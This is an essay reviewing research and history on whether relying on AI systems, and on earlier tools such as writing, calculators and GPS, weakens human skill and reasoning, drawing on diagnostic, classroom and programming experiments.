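# Letting machines keep human knowledge: the effects on human reasoning

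## What does it mean for machines to be the keepers of knowledge?

People now leave much of the work of maintaining human knowledge to AI systems. Students ask chatbots to explain proofs, doctors ask them what a patient might have, and programmers let them write and test code. Researchers disagree about whether human reasoning weakens as a result. Economists have modeled how it could happen, psychologists and physicians have run experiments on learners and professionals, and since the autumn of 2026 mathematicians have had to ask what happens to a field when machines supply the proofs.

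A *knowledge custodian* is whoever stores knowledge, passes it on, checks it and renews it. Passing it on means getting the right knowledge to the person who needs it, in a form they can use. Checking means looking for errors both in the knowledge itself and in how it is applied to a case. Renewing means adding new knowledge and dropping what no longer holds, which never ends because new diseases appear and old treatments stop working. Different parties can do these four jobs, as in modern medicine, where publishers, teachers, reviewers, researchers and the doctor at the bedside share them.

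### One diagnosis, three custodians

A patient who has a fever, a headache and aching joints a week after returning from the tropics could have influenza or dengue, a mosquito-borne infection whose early symptoms closely resemble those of influenza (von Felten, Schöning et al., *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025).

A doctor who has only a medical library relies on it to store knowledge, and on its editors for whatever checking they did before printing. The doctor has to do the rest: suspect dengue before looking it up, read the chapter, compare it with the patient, choose a test, and notice if something doesn't fit. If the case is unusual, the doctor may add a report on it to the library.

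A search engine takes over much of the work of passing on knowledge. A doctor types in a patient's symptoms and gets a page on dengue, even if dengue hadn't come to mind. Ranking the results is also a rough way of checking them. But the pages describe dengue in general, so the doctor still has to judge whether the description fits this patient.

An AI agent (a program that uses a language model and tools such as search to work towards a goal in a series of steps) works on the case itself. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) describes PULSE, an agent that retrieves scientific papers and uses them to reason about the patient. Its accuracy held steady for rare diseases, while physicians' accuracy fell. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step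 encounters, in which a human or machine decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. MAI-DxO, a system designed with physicians, was more accurate for the money spent on tests than either human doctors or commercial language models.

Results outside such benchmarks have been worse. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) cites an evaluation of an earlier generation of language models on 2,400 real patient cases. Physicians' diagnoses were clearly more accurate, and the models often strayed from treatment guidelines and misread laboratory values. Still, the division of labour has clearly shifted. The agent stores knowledge, passes it on, and does much of the checking, since it weighs dengue against influenza as test results arrive. The doctor is left to check the agent, which is harder than it sounds. PULSE helped physicians correct their initial errors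 and consider more possibilities, but it also brought a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without verifying it enough.

Renewal is the job that diagnostic agents have done least, but machines in other fields have started doing it. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, they do a growing share of the leading AI laboratories' own research, and AI-written proofs have settled famous open problems in mathematics. People therefore delegate reasoning to machines as well as storage, and in some fields they also delegate discovery.

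In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) distinguished reliably transmitting a true statement from understanding why it is true, and argued that language models only transmit information that people have already justified. That claim doesn't hold for a machine that proves a new theorem. The rest of the argument still holds, and may get stronger as the machines improve, because people have less reason to work out why an answer is right when the answers are reliably right.

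### General, context-specific and tacit knowledge

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) divide the knowledge needed for a decision into two kinds. *General knowledge* consists of principles useful to a whole community. In medicine, it covers anatomy, bacteria and viruses, diseases and standard treatments. *Context-specific knowledge* consists of facts about one case, such as a patient's symptoms and physical condition.

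They treat general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case as complements, but only general knowledge is of any use alone. A doctor who knows medicine but has barely examined the patient can still offer some rudimentary treatment, whereas a perfect list of symptoms is useless to a doctor who doesn't understand how diseases work. This seems right for a person who has to act on advice. It is less obviously right when the agent orders the test and chooses the drug itself, because the patient might then recover without anybody in the room understanding why. By that point people have handed over the checking too, and nobody can object when the agent gets it wrong.

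*Tacit knowledge* is skill that nobody can fully write down and that people learn by working beside someone who has it. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) quotes him: "An art which cannot be specified in detail cannot be transmitted by prescription." An apprentice watches and copies the master, and picks up rules the master could not have stated. Ide's example is investment banking, where filling in a financial model is a standard procedure, but choosing the right model and spotting the anomaly the procedure misses take judgement. Experienced doctors have something similar, which medical educators call illness scripts. These are compact mental patterns that link who tends to get a disease, what it does in the body and how it looks in a patient.

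A complete written record can therefore be useless to its owners. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, whom Ide also quotes, holds that no set of instructions can be complete, because spelling out everything would cost too much and carrying out instructions always takes judgement and dexterity. But even a record with nothing missing can be unhelpful to its readers. Von Felten and colleagues give a well-known example from breast-cancer screening. Suppose 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. How likely is it that a woman with a positive result has cancer?

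Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 99 also test positive. So 8 of the 107 women who test positive have cancer, or about 7%. Many people, including physicians, answer 80% when asked for this percentage, even though they have been given every number they need to work it out.

A machine can easily do this sum, so it could still use the record. But a person who cannot do the reasoning cannot tell a sound interpretation of the record from an unsound one, and has to accept whichever the machine supplies.

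### The by-product of working things out

Suppose the doctor in the dengue case has no agent and spends an evening on the problem. The patient gets a diagnosis, and the doctor learns a little more about how dengue presents, mentions it to colleagues, and perhaps publishes the case. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) uses a physician's hard diagnosis to make the same point, that the effort answers a question about one patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge. The doctor does all the work but gets only the first of these benefits.

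Economists call the second benefit, what other people gain from one person's learning, a *learning externality*. The learner has no private reason to count it, so people do less of this learning than would be good for everyone. This was true before AI existed. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug. The engineer gets a working system, but would earn almost nothing for writing up the solution on a public forum, even though it would help many future developers.

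An accurate agent removes the doctor's own reason to spend the evening studying, so the general knowledge that study produces as a by-product is lost too. This can happen without anyone acting foolishly, and the patient may even get a better answer. A textbook, by contrast, makes the doctor's effort more productive without doing the work. The MIT Stone Center's plain-language summary of the economists' paper contrasts online resources, which can teach a person about finance, with a future agent that might pick that person's investments or trade on their behalf. In the formal version of the argument, general knowledge disappears altogether under some conditions. The argument is weaker if machines themselves add enough general knowledge, for instance by pooling the unusual cases they encounter.

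It also weakens if people put the freed effort to good use, but opinions differ on whether they will. Acemoglu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to whether AI's information complements human learning or substitutes for it. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has called AI "the ultimate tool to help scientists". Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore told JMIR, a medical journal, that AI can give students more cases than any single hospital could, with instant feedback. *From de-skilling to up-skilling*, a paper on how AI will augment physicians, identifies documentation, billing and scheduling as work for machines, and giving up billing seems unlikely to weaken a doctor's diagnostic skill. Kallel and El Louadi argue that the mechanism of collapse would fail if people systematically moved their freed effort to harder problems that also add to public knowledge.

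Those who are worried reply that people learn to think by making the effort themselves. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes two possible effects of AI, and both can occur. AI may gather and summarise data, leaving an experienced physician's working memory free for complex judgement. It may also spare a trainee the struggle of putting a diagnosis together alone, so that the trainee never builds a solid mental model of the disease.

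An important question is whether a person can learn to judge diagnoses without having made many. Ganjoo, interviewed in an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), expects physicians to matter less as repositories of knowledge and more as people who can challenge and override a machine's output. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain how physicians would acquire this ability. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) raises the uncomfortable but untested possibility that doctors lean on AI most in unfamiliar and ambiguous cases, which are the ones they could learn the most from.

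### Three effects and how to measure them

People often argue past each other about "weaker reasoning" because it can mean several things. *Skill loss*, which medical writers call deskilling, is the decline of an existing ability through lack of practice. *Failure to acquire skill*, or never-skilling, means never forming an ability because a tool did the work that would have taught it. *Overreliance* is accepting a wrong answer that one could have caught. It requires no change in ability, so it can happen to an excellent doctor on the first day with a new tool. If repeated often enough, it may develop into what *AI In Dental Education* and other medical papers call mis-skilling, where people absorb the machine's errors into their own reasoning.

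To detect skill loss, researchers have to test the same people without the tool, before and after a period of using it. Ideally they also follow a group that never got the tool, since changes in the season or the mix of patients can affect scores too. Such studies are rare. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four medical databases in the summer of 2026 and found only one study, on colonoscopy, with direct evidence on clinicians.

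That design cannot detect a failure to acquire skill, because there was no earlier skill to measure. Researchers instead have to compare learners who trained with the tool with similar learners who trained without it, and test both groups unaided. One poor unaided score from a practising doctor cannot show whether the skill has faded or never formed. Greengrass suggests looking at how fast the doctor relearns. Memory researchers have found that people regain forgotten material faster than they learn new material, so a doctor who once knew the pattern should recover it quickly after seeing it again, while one who never knew it should take longer. For clinicians who use AI, this is still a prediction, not a finding.

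Measuring overreliance requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people sort fictitious patients into common cold, influenza and dengue, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's suggestion. A case counts as overreliance only if the first answer was right, the advice was wrong, and the person switched. If the first answer and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine. The measure is therefore the share of cases in which the person kept their answer, out of those where they were initially right and the machine was wrong, and the ideal is 100%.

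Other experimenters plant errors in the advice they give people. Sánchez describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These effects are large, though the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a system in clinical use would be. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so we can't tell which mistakes a given reader would have avoided without one.

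Good results with the tool present don't show whether any of the three effects has occurred. If three doctors accept every diagnosis from an agent that is right 95% of the time, all three will match its accuracy, even if one has lost the skill, one never had it, and one is a superb diagnostician who has stopped examining the cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that users who follow every suggestion from an accurate system will perform well but are merely complying. Many studies nonetheless test only whether a person with AI does better than a person without it. That comparison can show whether patients are better off in the short term, but, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes, it does not address overreliance itself.

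The machine's own score is no better a guide. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023. The physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. Access to the model therefore gave the physicians little of its advantage. None of the three scores shows how well those physicians would do unaided after a year of working with the model, which is what matters for skill loss.

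## Did writing, calculators and search engines weaken human abilities?

Plato's *Phaedrus* (around 370 BC) contains the best-known early version of the worry that writing weakens memory. In a story Socrates tells, the Egyptian god Theuth promises King Thamus that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus expects the opposite, because people who trust written marks will stop exercising their own memory. He calls writing "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding" (English translation from the Perseus Digital Library). He also predicts that people will read a great deal without a teacher and seem to know things they don't.

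Socrates adds his own complaint that a puzzled reader can't question a text, because it only repeats the same words. Anyone can read it, and if someone attacks it unfairly, its author has to defend it. Socrates concludes that writing is useful only for reminding people of what they already know, a use he recommends for old age. The knowledge he values is in the learner's own mind, where the learner can use it to answer objections, and it takes time to develop. He compares it to a crop that a sensible farmer waits eight months to harvest, and writing to a garden planted for fun that blooms in eight days.

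Much of this second complaint doesn't apply to chatbots, which answer questions and adjust their explanations to the reader. Thamus's point about practice still applies, and chatbots may make the problem worse, because the reader of a scroll at least had to work out what it meant. It is hard to say whether Thamus was right about writing, because nobody tested the memories of Greeks before and after they learned to read.

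### Calculators

The evidence on calculators is much better. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) reviews two meta-analyses, by Hembree and Dessart (1986) and Ellington (2003), which together pool the results of 133 studies. The studies compared pupils who used calculators in lessons with pupils who didn't. Both meta-analyses report the gap between the groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

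The most relevant tests are those that pupils took without a calculator. Hembree and Dessart found a gap of 0.14 in favour of pupils who had used calculators in lessons, while Ellington found −0.02, which is almost no difference. When pupils could also use calculators in the test, the gaps in calculation grew to 0.64 and 0.32. Much of that gain disappeared without the device, so the second pair of results alone would overstate how much calculators had improved children's own arithmetic.

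The one exception was fourth-graders, who are nine or ten years old. Calculator use lowered their unaided scores by 0.15, though this figure rests on only seven studies. In an international comparison from 2007, ten-year-olds also did worse in countries that let them use calculators freely than in countries that restricted or banned calculators, while fourteen-year-olds scored higher in countries with free use than in countries with a ban. Countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the idea that a calculator does most harm while a child is still learning the operation it performs.

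These studies mostly tested calculators alongside ordinary teaching. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000), the dissertation that preceded the 2003 meta-analysis, drew its main conclusions from classes that added calculators to traditional instruction. The studies therefore show that children with calculators still learn to calculate when a teacher also shows them how. We don't know from this what would have happened if schools had dropped arithmetic. We also know little about how long the skill lasted, because most researchers tested pupils immediately after the lessons.

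An English project called Calculator-Aware Number suggests how much the teaching matters. Its pupils had calculators throughout primary school, but their teachers also taught them to break numbers apart in their heads and expected them to decide for themselves when to use a calculator. In a later comparison, the project's pupils were more fluent in arithmetic and used calculators less than pupils from other schools.

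### Search engines and satellite navigation

Psychologists call handing a mental task to a tool or another person *cognitive offloading*. The best-known experiments on offloading memory to computers are in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. In one of them, 60 people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. Later, the people who expected the statements to be erased recalled about 30% of them, and the others recalled about 20%. In another experiment, people remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself.

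In the same paper, Sparrow and colleagues also reported that hard trivia questions made people think of computers. They inferred this from how slowly people then named the ink colour of words such as "Google". Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated this test in 2018 with a larger sample, as part of a project to replicate social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and found no such effect. The result about saving and erasing has more support. In 2021 Schooler and Storm found that people did remember saved information less well, but only if they had reason to trust the saving process.

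That condition makes the result look more like a sensible choice about what to memorise than like damage. Saving can even help. Storm and Stone found in 2015 that people who saved one file before studying another remembered the second file better. An experiment that lasts one session can't show that someone's ability to remember has got worse, only that they didn't store certain facts. That could still matter a good deal if they later need those facts to reason with.

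Satellite navigation is a more worrying case. In 2008 Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk unfamiliar routes with a GPS device, with a paper map, or after someone had shown them the way. The GPS users reached their destinations but learned less about the routes than the people who had been shown the way, and later drew worse sketch maps of them.

Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot looked for longer-term decline in 2020. They tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Three years later they retested 13 of the drivers, and those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined most. The heavy users didn't seem to have started out with a worse sense of direction, which is some evidence that GPS use caused the decline. But the drivers chose how much to use GPS, and the retested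 group was very small. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), which models irreversible dependence on AI, gives the correlation between GPS use and decline as −0.68, but with only 13 people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9.

Park and colleagues mistakenly treat this correlation as a loss of roughly 30% of spatial ability. A correlation measures how closely use and decline went together, not how large the decline was. The paper also cites brain scans of London taxi drivers, who memorise the city's streets to get a licence. These drivers have a larger posterior hippocampus, a region involved in spatial memory, than bus drivers on fixed routes. This is fairly good evidence that years of practice build the ability, but we can learn little from it about how far an ordinary driver's ability falls when a phone gives directions.

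### Groups that lost what they knew

All of these studies look at individuals. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that a whole community in Tasmania had lost knowledge it once had. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its early inhabitants made bone tools and caught fish, but evidence of both largely disappears after about 4,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a much simpler toolkit than people on the mainland and no fitted winter clothing, despite the cold winters.

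Henrich's explanation is that a few thousand people were too few to keep difficult skills going. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, by an amount α on average, but results vary, with a spread β, and occasionally a lucky or gifted learner surpasses the model. The larger the group, the more likely it is to contain such a learner. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

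−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

If this is negative, the skill decays. A hard skill has a large α compared with β, so a group needs more people to maintain it. If α is eight times β, the group needs about 1,700 learners to hold its level. If α is nine times β, it needs about 4,600. A group can therefore lose its complicated skills and keep its simple ones without anyone becoming less intelligent.

The Tasmanian case is disputed. Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' toolkits depends on their environment and how they get food, rather than on their numbers. Other archaeologists have suggested that Tasmanians gave up fishing because seals and seabirds were a better source of fat. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues criticized the wider theory, partly because in many small societies children learn mostly from their parents and don't seek out the best practitioner. If the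 critics are right, Tasmanians may have dropped tools they no longer needed, which wouldn't be a troubling loss, but the archaeological evidence doesn't settle the dispute.

In 2011, Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich described a clearer case, from Greenland. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older, more knowledgeable members of an isolated Inuit group in the northwest. The survivors couldn't work out how to make kayaks, bows or the long entrance passages that keep snow houses warm, although they still needed these things and had seen them in use all their lives. They got the skills back about forty years later, when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them.

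Neither community had written records, but two sociologists, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, argued in 1995 that a modern society with such records could also lose knowledge. They studied nuclear weapons design and interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories. The designers had reports, drawings and computer programs, but the programs only approximated what happens in an explosion, so designers had to judge whether a change to a design was safe to ignore. This judgement was tacit knowledge, and they sharpened it by comparing their predictions with real tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi pointed out that Britain and the Soviet Union still needed years to build their first bombs, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and Soviet spies had supplied detailed information. They suggested that if a generation stopped designing and testing, the ability could fade so far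 that people would have to partly reinvent it.

Something like this did happen with Fogbank, a classified material that the United States made for a submarine-launched warhead until 1989. When the government wanted more about a decade later, the plant was gone, few records of the process existed and most of the people who had made it had left. Engineers rebuilt the process from what they had, but the product didn't come out right. According to an account Los Alamos published in 2009, one of the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which the modern process removed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect records would have left it out. The engineers recovered the process after years of work.

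No machine took over the thinking in these cases, but they bear on AI because they show that a difficult skill needs enough people practising it to survive. N in Henrich's model needn't be the whole population. If a million people work in a field but only a few hundred still do a certain task themselves, N for that task is probably the few hundred.

### Were the old alarms false?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that history should make us sceptical of predictions of cognitive decline. Writing extended memory, printing spread knowledge to far more people, and calculators required mathematicians to work at a higher level. People have wrongly predicted decline many times, which is a reason to consider the next such prediction less likely before examining the evidence for it.

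Some of the narrow predictions about lost abilities were probably right. Few people now memorise long poems, and GPS users seem to learn less about the places they travel through. The larger prediction, that people would end up less capable overall, mostly failed. Kallel and El Louadi themselves credit adaptive responses by people and institutions for this, and schools that kept teaching arithmetic are a good example. If schools did so partly because parents and teachers were worried about calculators, then the worry was useful, and the good outcome is no reason to ignore the next such worry.

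The cases also differ in what the tool took over. A calculator does the long division, but the child still has to see that the problem calls for division and notice when the answer is absurd. A search engine finds a page that the reader must still interpret. GPS chooses the whole route, and the evidence of decline is most worrying there. Kallel and El Louadi accept that AI agents may break the pattern, because they are the first tools that can replace inference itself. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, makes a similar point about education. Earlier technologies automated the simpler mental work, and schools responded by shifting their teaching to work that machines couldn't do. Now students delegate the more complex work too. In an analysis of about 575,000 student conversations with Anthropic's Claude, the most common kinds of delegated work were creating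 (40%) and analysing (30%). Fan cautions that this doesn't show what students fail to learn.

Continued teaching seems to matter nearly as much. Children who used calculators still learned arithmetic from their teachers, but hardly anyone teaches drivers to build a mental map of a city. Fogbank is the extreme example, because for about a decade nobody made it or learned how to make it.

Losing a skill does little harm when the tool always works, and calculators nearly always do. The loss can be dangerous when a person has to take over, as when an autopilot hands control back to a pilot. Language models' failures are often harder to spot than a blank screen or a lost signal, and a user who can't do the reasoning may not notice them, as with the mammogram sum. For these reasons, the calculator is a poor precedent for an AI agent that does the reasoning, unless schools and employers deliberately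 keep people practising.

### The case that tools make judgement more valuable

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) make a more optimistic argument, which doesn't depend on the tool being simple. The title of their paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, comes from Steve Jobs, who compared the computer to a bicycle because it makes the mind more efficient. They divide a worker's ability into three parts. *Implementation skill* is the ability to carry out the work, such as doing the calculations and drawings for a new product. *Opportunity judgement* is the ability to spot something worth improving. *Payoff judgement* is the ability to decide what to do with a result, as when a doctor who has a diagnosis must choose a treatment.

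In the simplest version of their model, a designer improves a product in rounds. In each round she spots a possible improvement with probability γ, and if she does, she makes it and gains a net benefit M. The process stops the first time she sees nothing to improve. Her expected total is

γM / (1 − γ).

Suppose design software raises M from 10 to 15. The total for a designer who spots improvements half the time rises from 10 to 15, while the total for one who spots them 80% of the time rises from 40 to 60. The software adds four times as much for the second designer because her better judgement gives her more occasions to use it.

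The result is reversed for implementation skill. In one version of the model, a worker with half the skill gets twice the boost from the tool. Agrawal and colleagues use this to explain why AI has often narrowed gaps between workers in the same firm. They expect the gaps to widen again as tools improve and differences in judgement come to matter most.

The effect of payoff judgement is less certain. A better diagnosis is worth more to a doctor who knows how to treat the disease. But people with a good tool also put in less effort, and if their effort drops so much that they succeed less often than before, the tool is worth less to those with good payoff judgement. This can happen in the paper's general model, though not in its diagnosis example.

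There is little direct evidence. Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment at a university debating competition that randomly gave some participants an AI tool. The tool helped weaker debaters express their arguments more clearly, while stronger ones improved in areas such as rebuttal and credibility. This fits the model if clarity depends on implementation and rebuttal depends on judgement, but the experiment didn't measure implementation and judgement separately.

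The bigger problem is that the model treats each worker's judgement as fixed, so using a tool never reduces it and saving effort now does no harm later. This is reasonable for an experienced designer over a year or two, but much less so for a beginner. If designers learn to see what is wrong with a product by doing hundreds of drawings themselves, then software that does the drawings makes judgement more valuable and also stops beginners from developing it. The bomb designers seem to have learned their judgement this way. But the pupils in the English calculator project learned when to trust a calculator because their teachers set out to teach them, so some kinds of judgement can perhaps be taught directly, without all of the drudgery.

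## Do learners reason worse after practising with AI?

In experiments that tested learners without AI after practice, some groups that had practised with AI did worse than those that had practised without it, many did about the same, and some did better. Most of these experiments examined whether learners failed to acquire a skill rather than whether they lost one, because the material was new to them.

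### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkish classrooms

Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023 and published it in *PNAS* in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked through practice problems and then took an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so a student who had understood the practice should have been able to do the exam.

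The classes differed only in what students could use during practice. A control group had textbooks and notes. A second group could also use GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model and kind of window but gave the model different instructions.

The prompt for GPT Base contained the practice problem and an instruction to act as a tutor and help the student solve it. For GPT Tutor, teachers added the correct solution, common student mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. The GPT Tutor prompt also included an instruction to give hints without giving away the answer. Students did not see either prompt.

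During practice, the control group scored about 28 out of 100, the GPT Base group 42 and the GPT Tutor group 65, gains of 48% and 127% over the control group. In the exam, the control and GPT Tutor groups both scored about 32, and the GPT Base group scored 27. Students who had practised with GPT Base, the open chatbot, therefore did 17% worse than the control group. The difference of about five points, or 0.19 standard deviations, is small, but it came from a single practice period.

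The practice scores were misleading because they measured what a student and GPT-4 could do together. A school that looked only at those scores would have concluded that both tools were far better than a textbook, when neither was. Bastani and colleagues found that the students were misled too. The GPT Base group didn't think they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor group wrongly thought they had done significantly better in the exam. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told the education magazine Tech & Learning that he had expected GPT Tutor to beat the control group.

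The harm from GPT Base could have come from students learning wrong methods from it, or from students copying its answers instead of working them out. Wrong methods were a serious possibility, because GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers gave it each of the 57 practice problems ten times. But most of its mistakes were errors of logic, which badly hurt students' practice scores but made little difference to their scores on the matching exam problems. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that copying was the main cause.

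If they are right, better models won't solve the problem. Current models would answer nearly all of the practice questions correctly, which would raise practice scores and give students even less reason to work through the questions themselves. A repeat of the experiment today would probably show a wider gap between practice and exam scores.

### Programmers learning a new library

The Turkish students were teenagers doing compulsory mathematics. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 adults who already knew how to program, more than half of them with at least seven years' experience. They had to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once, which was new to all of them. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it as fast as they could. Half could ask a chat assistant, which ran on GPT-4o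 and could write the full solution to either task. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The group with the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without it about 65%. (Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the second figure as 67% in its summary, but a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.) The effect was 0.74 standard deviations, much larger than in Turkey, but its true size is quite uncertain because each group had only 26 people.

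The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. Missing out on debugging skills is a problem because people need them to check code that a machine has written.

The assistant didn't save much time. People who had it took about 23 minutes on average, compared with about 25 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Four people without it ran out of time on the second task, so their group completed less of the work but still did better on the quiz.

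Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
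| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the second task | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly better than the group without an assistant. The twelve in the bottom three rows averaged about 33%. On these figures, the whole loss came from people who used the assistant to avoid understanding the code, and it did no harm to those who used it to help them understand.

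But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Those who kept asking it to fix their code took the longest and learned the least, perhaps because this is a bad way to learn or perhaps because they were already struggling. With only two to seven people in each row, the table is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them.

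### Essays and brain activity

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, reported the result that has probably worried the public most. They used scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG) to record the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Over three sessions, one group of 18 wrote with a language model, another with a search engine and a third with no tools. Connectivity, the coupling between signals from different parts of the scalp, was strongest in the group with no tools and weakest in the language-model group. The language-model group also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

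Only 18 people came back for a fourth session, in which the language-model group wrote without the model and the group that had used no tools wrote with it. The former language-model users showed weaker brain connectivity in two frequency bands, which the researchers took as a sign of under-engagement. They warned of a "cognitive debt" that builds up with use.

In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that a study with this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They couldn't tell how the researchers had corrected for running up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data. They also found that the paper gave opposite results in two places for who could quote their essays correctly in the fourth session. People in that session were writing on topics they had used before, so familiarity could explain some of the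 differences.

Even if the measurements are right, they don't show harm. Weaker connectivity can reflect a change in attention, strategy or motivation, and people presumably also use their brains less while dividing with a calculator. It isn't surprising that people can't quote sentences they didn't write. The people who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as those who used no tool, which doesn't fit the idea that every tool adds to a debt. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that scientists also warned against reading too much into the study. The study is reasonable evidence that people are less involved in an essay when a chatbot helps to write it, but very weak evidence that they think less well afterwards.

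### Learners who gained

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies that workers could send, change or ignore. Workers with access resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the newest and least skilled gained the most.

To find out whether the workers had learned anything, the researchers looked at how fast they worked when the assistant broke down. Workers who had used it for three months were faster during these outages than they had been before they got it, while those who had used it for only a month were not much faster. The improvement appeared among workers who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely, and not among those who had often ignored them.

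This looks like the opposite of the programmers' result, since the people who relied most on the machine learned most. The likely reason is that support workers send the suggested replies to real customers and see at once how the customers react. The suggestions also spread the habits of the best workers, so a new worker who follows them is in effect copying an expert. The programmers who pasted in finished code got working code but didn't practise what the quiz tested.

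The evidence from the outages is fairly rough because they were rare, didn't happen at random and may have coincided with unusual kinds of chat. The researchers could also measure only how long chats lasted during the outages, and shorter chats aren't always better. A newer randomised experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), also found that customer-service agents worked faster with AI, but it left learning and deskilling to future research.

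*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the clearest gain among students using an ordinary chatbot. In the experiment, 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. In a test without AI straight afterwards, the control group got 56% of the questions right and the AI group scored about 7 percentage points higher, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later, the AI group was still about 4 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations) and wrote somewhat better essays unaided. Both of these later results fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

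Some of the immediate gain may come from rule-breaking. Students in the AI group more often admitted to breaking the rules during the first test, and excluding everyone who admitted this reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the later results don't have this problem.

Several trials of purpose-built AI tutors have also found gains:

- In undergraduate physics, students learned more from an AI tutor than from active-learning classes, at least when tested immediately. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) summarises this trial.
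- *StudentBench* (2026) compared an hour with an AI tutor to an hour with a human one, using questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. Students improved by equivalent amounts.
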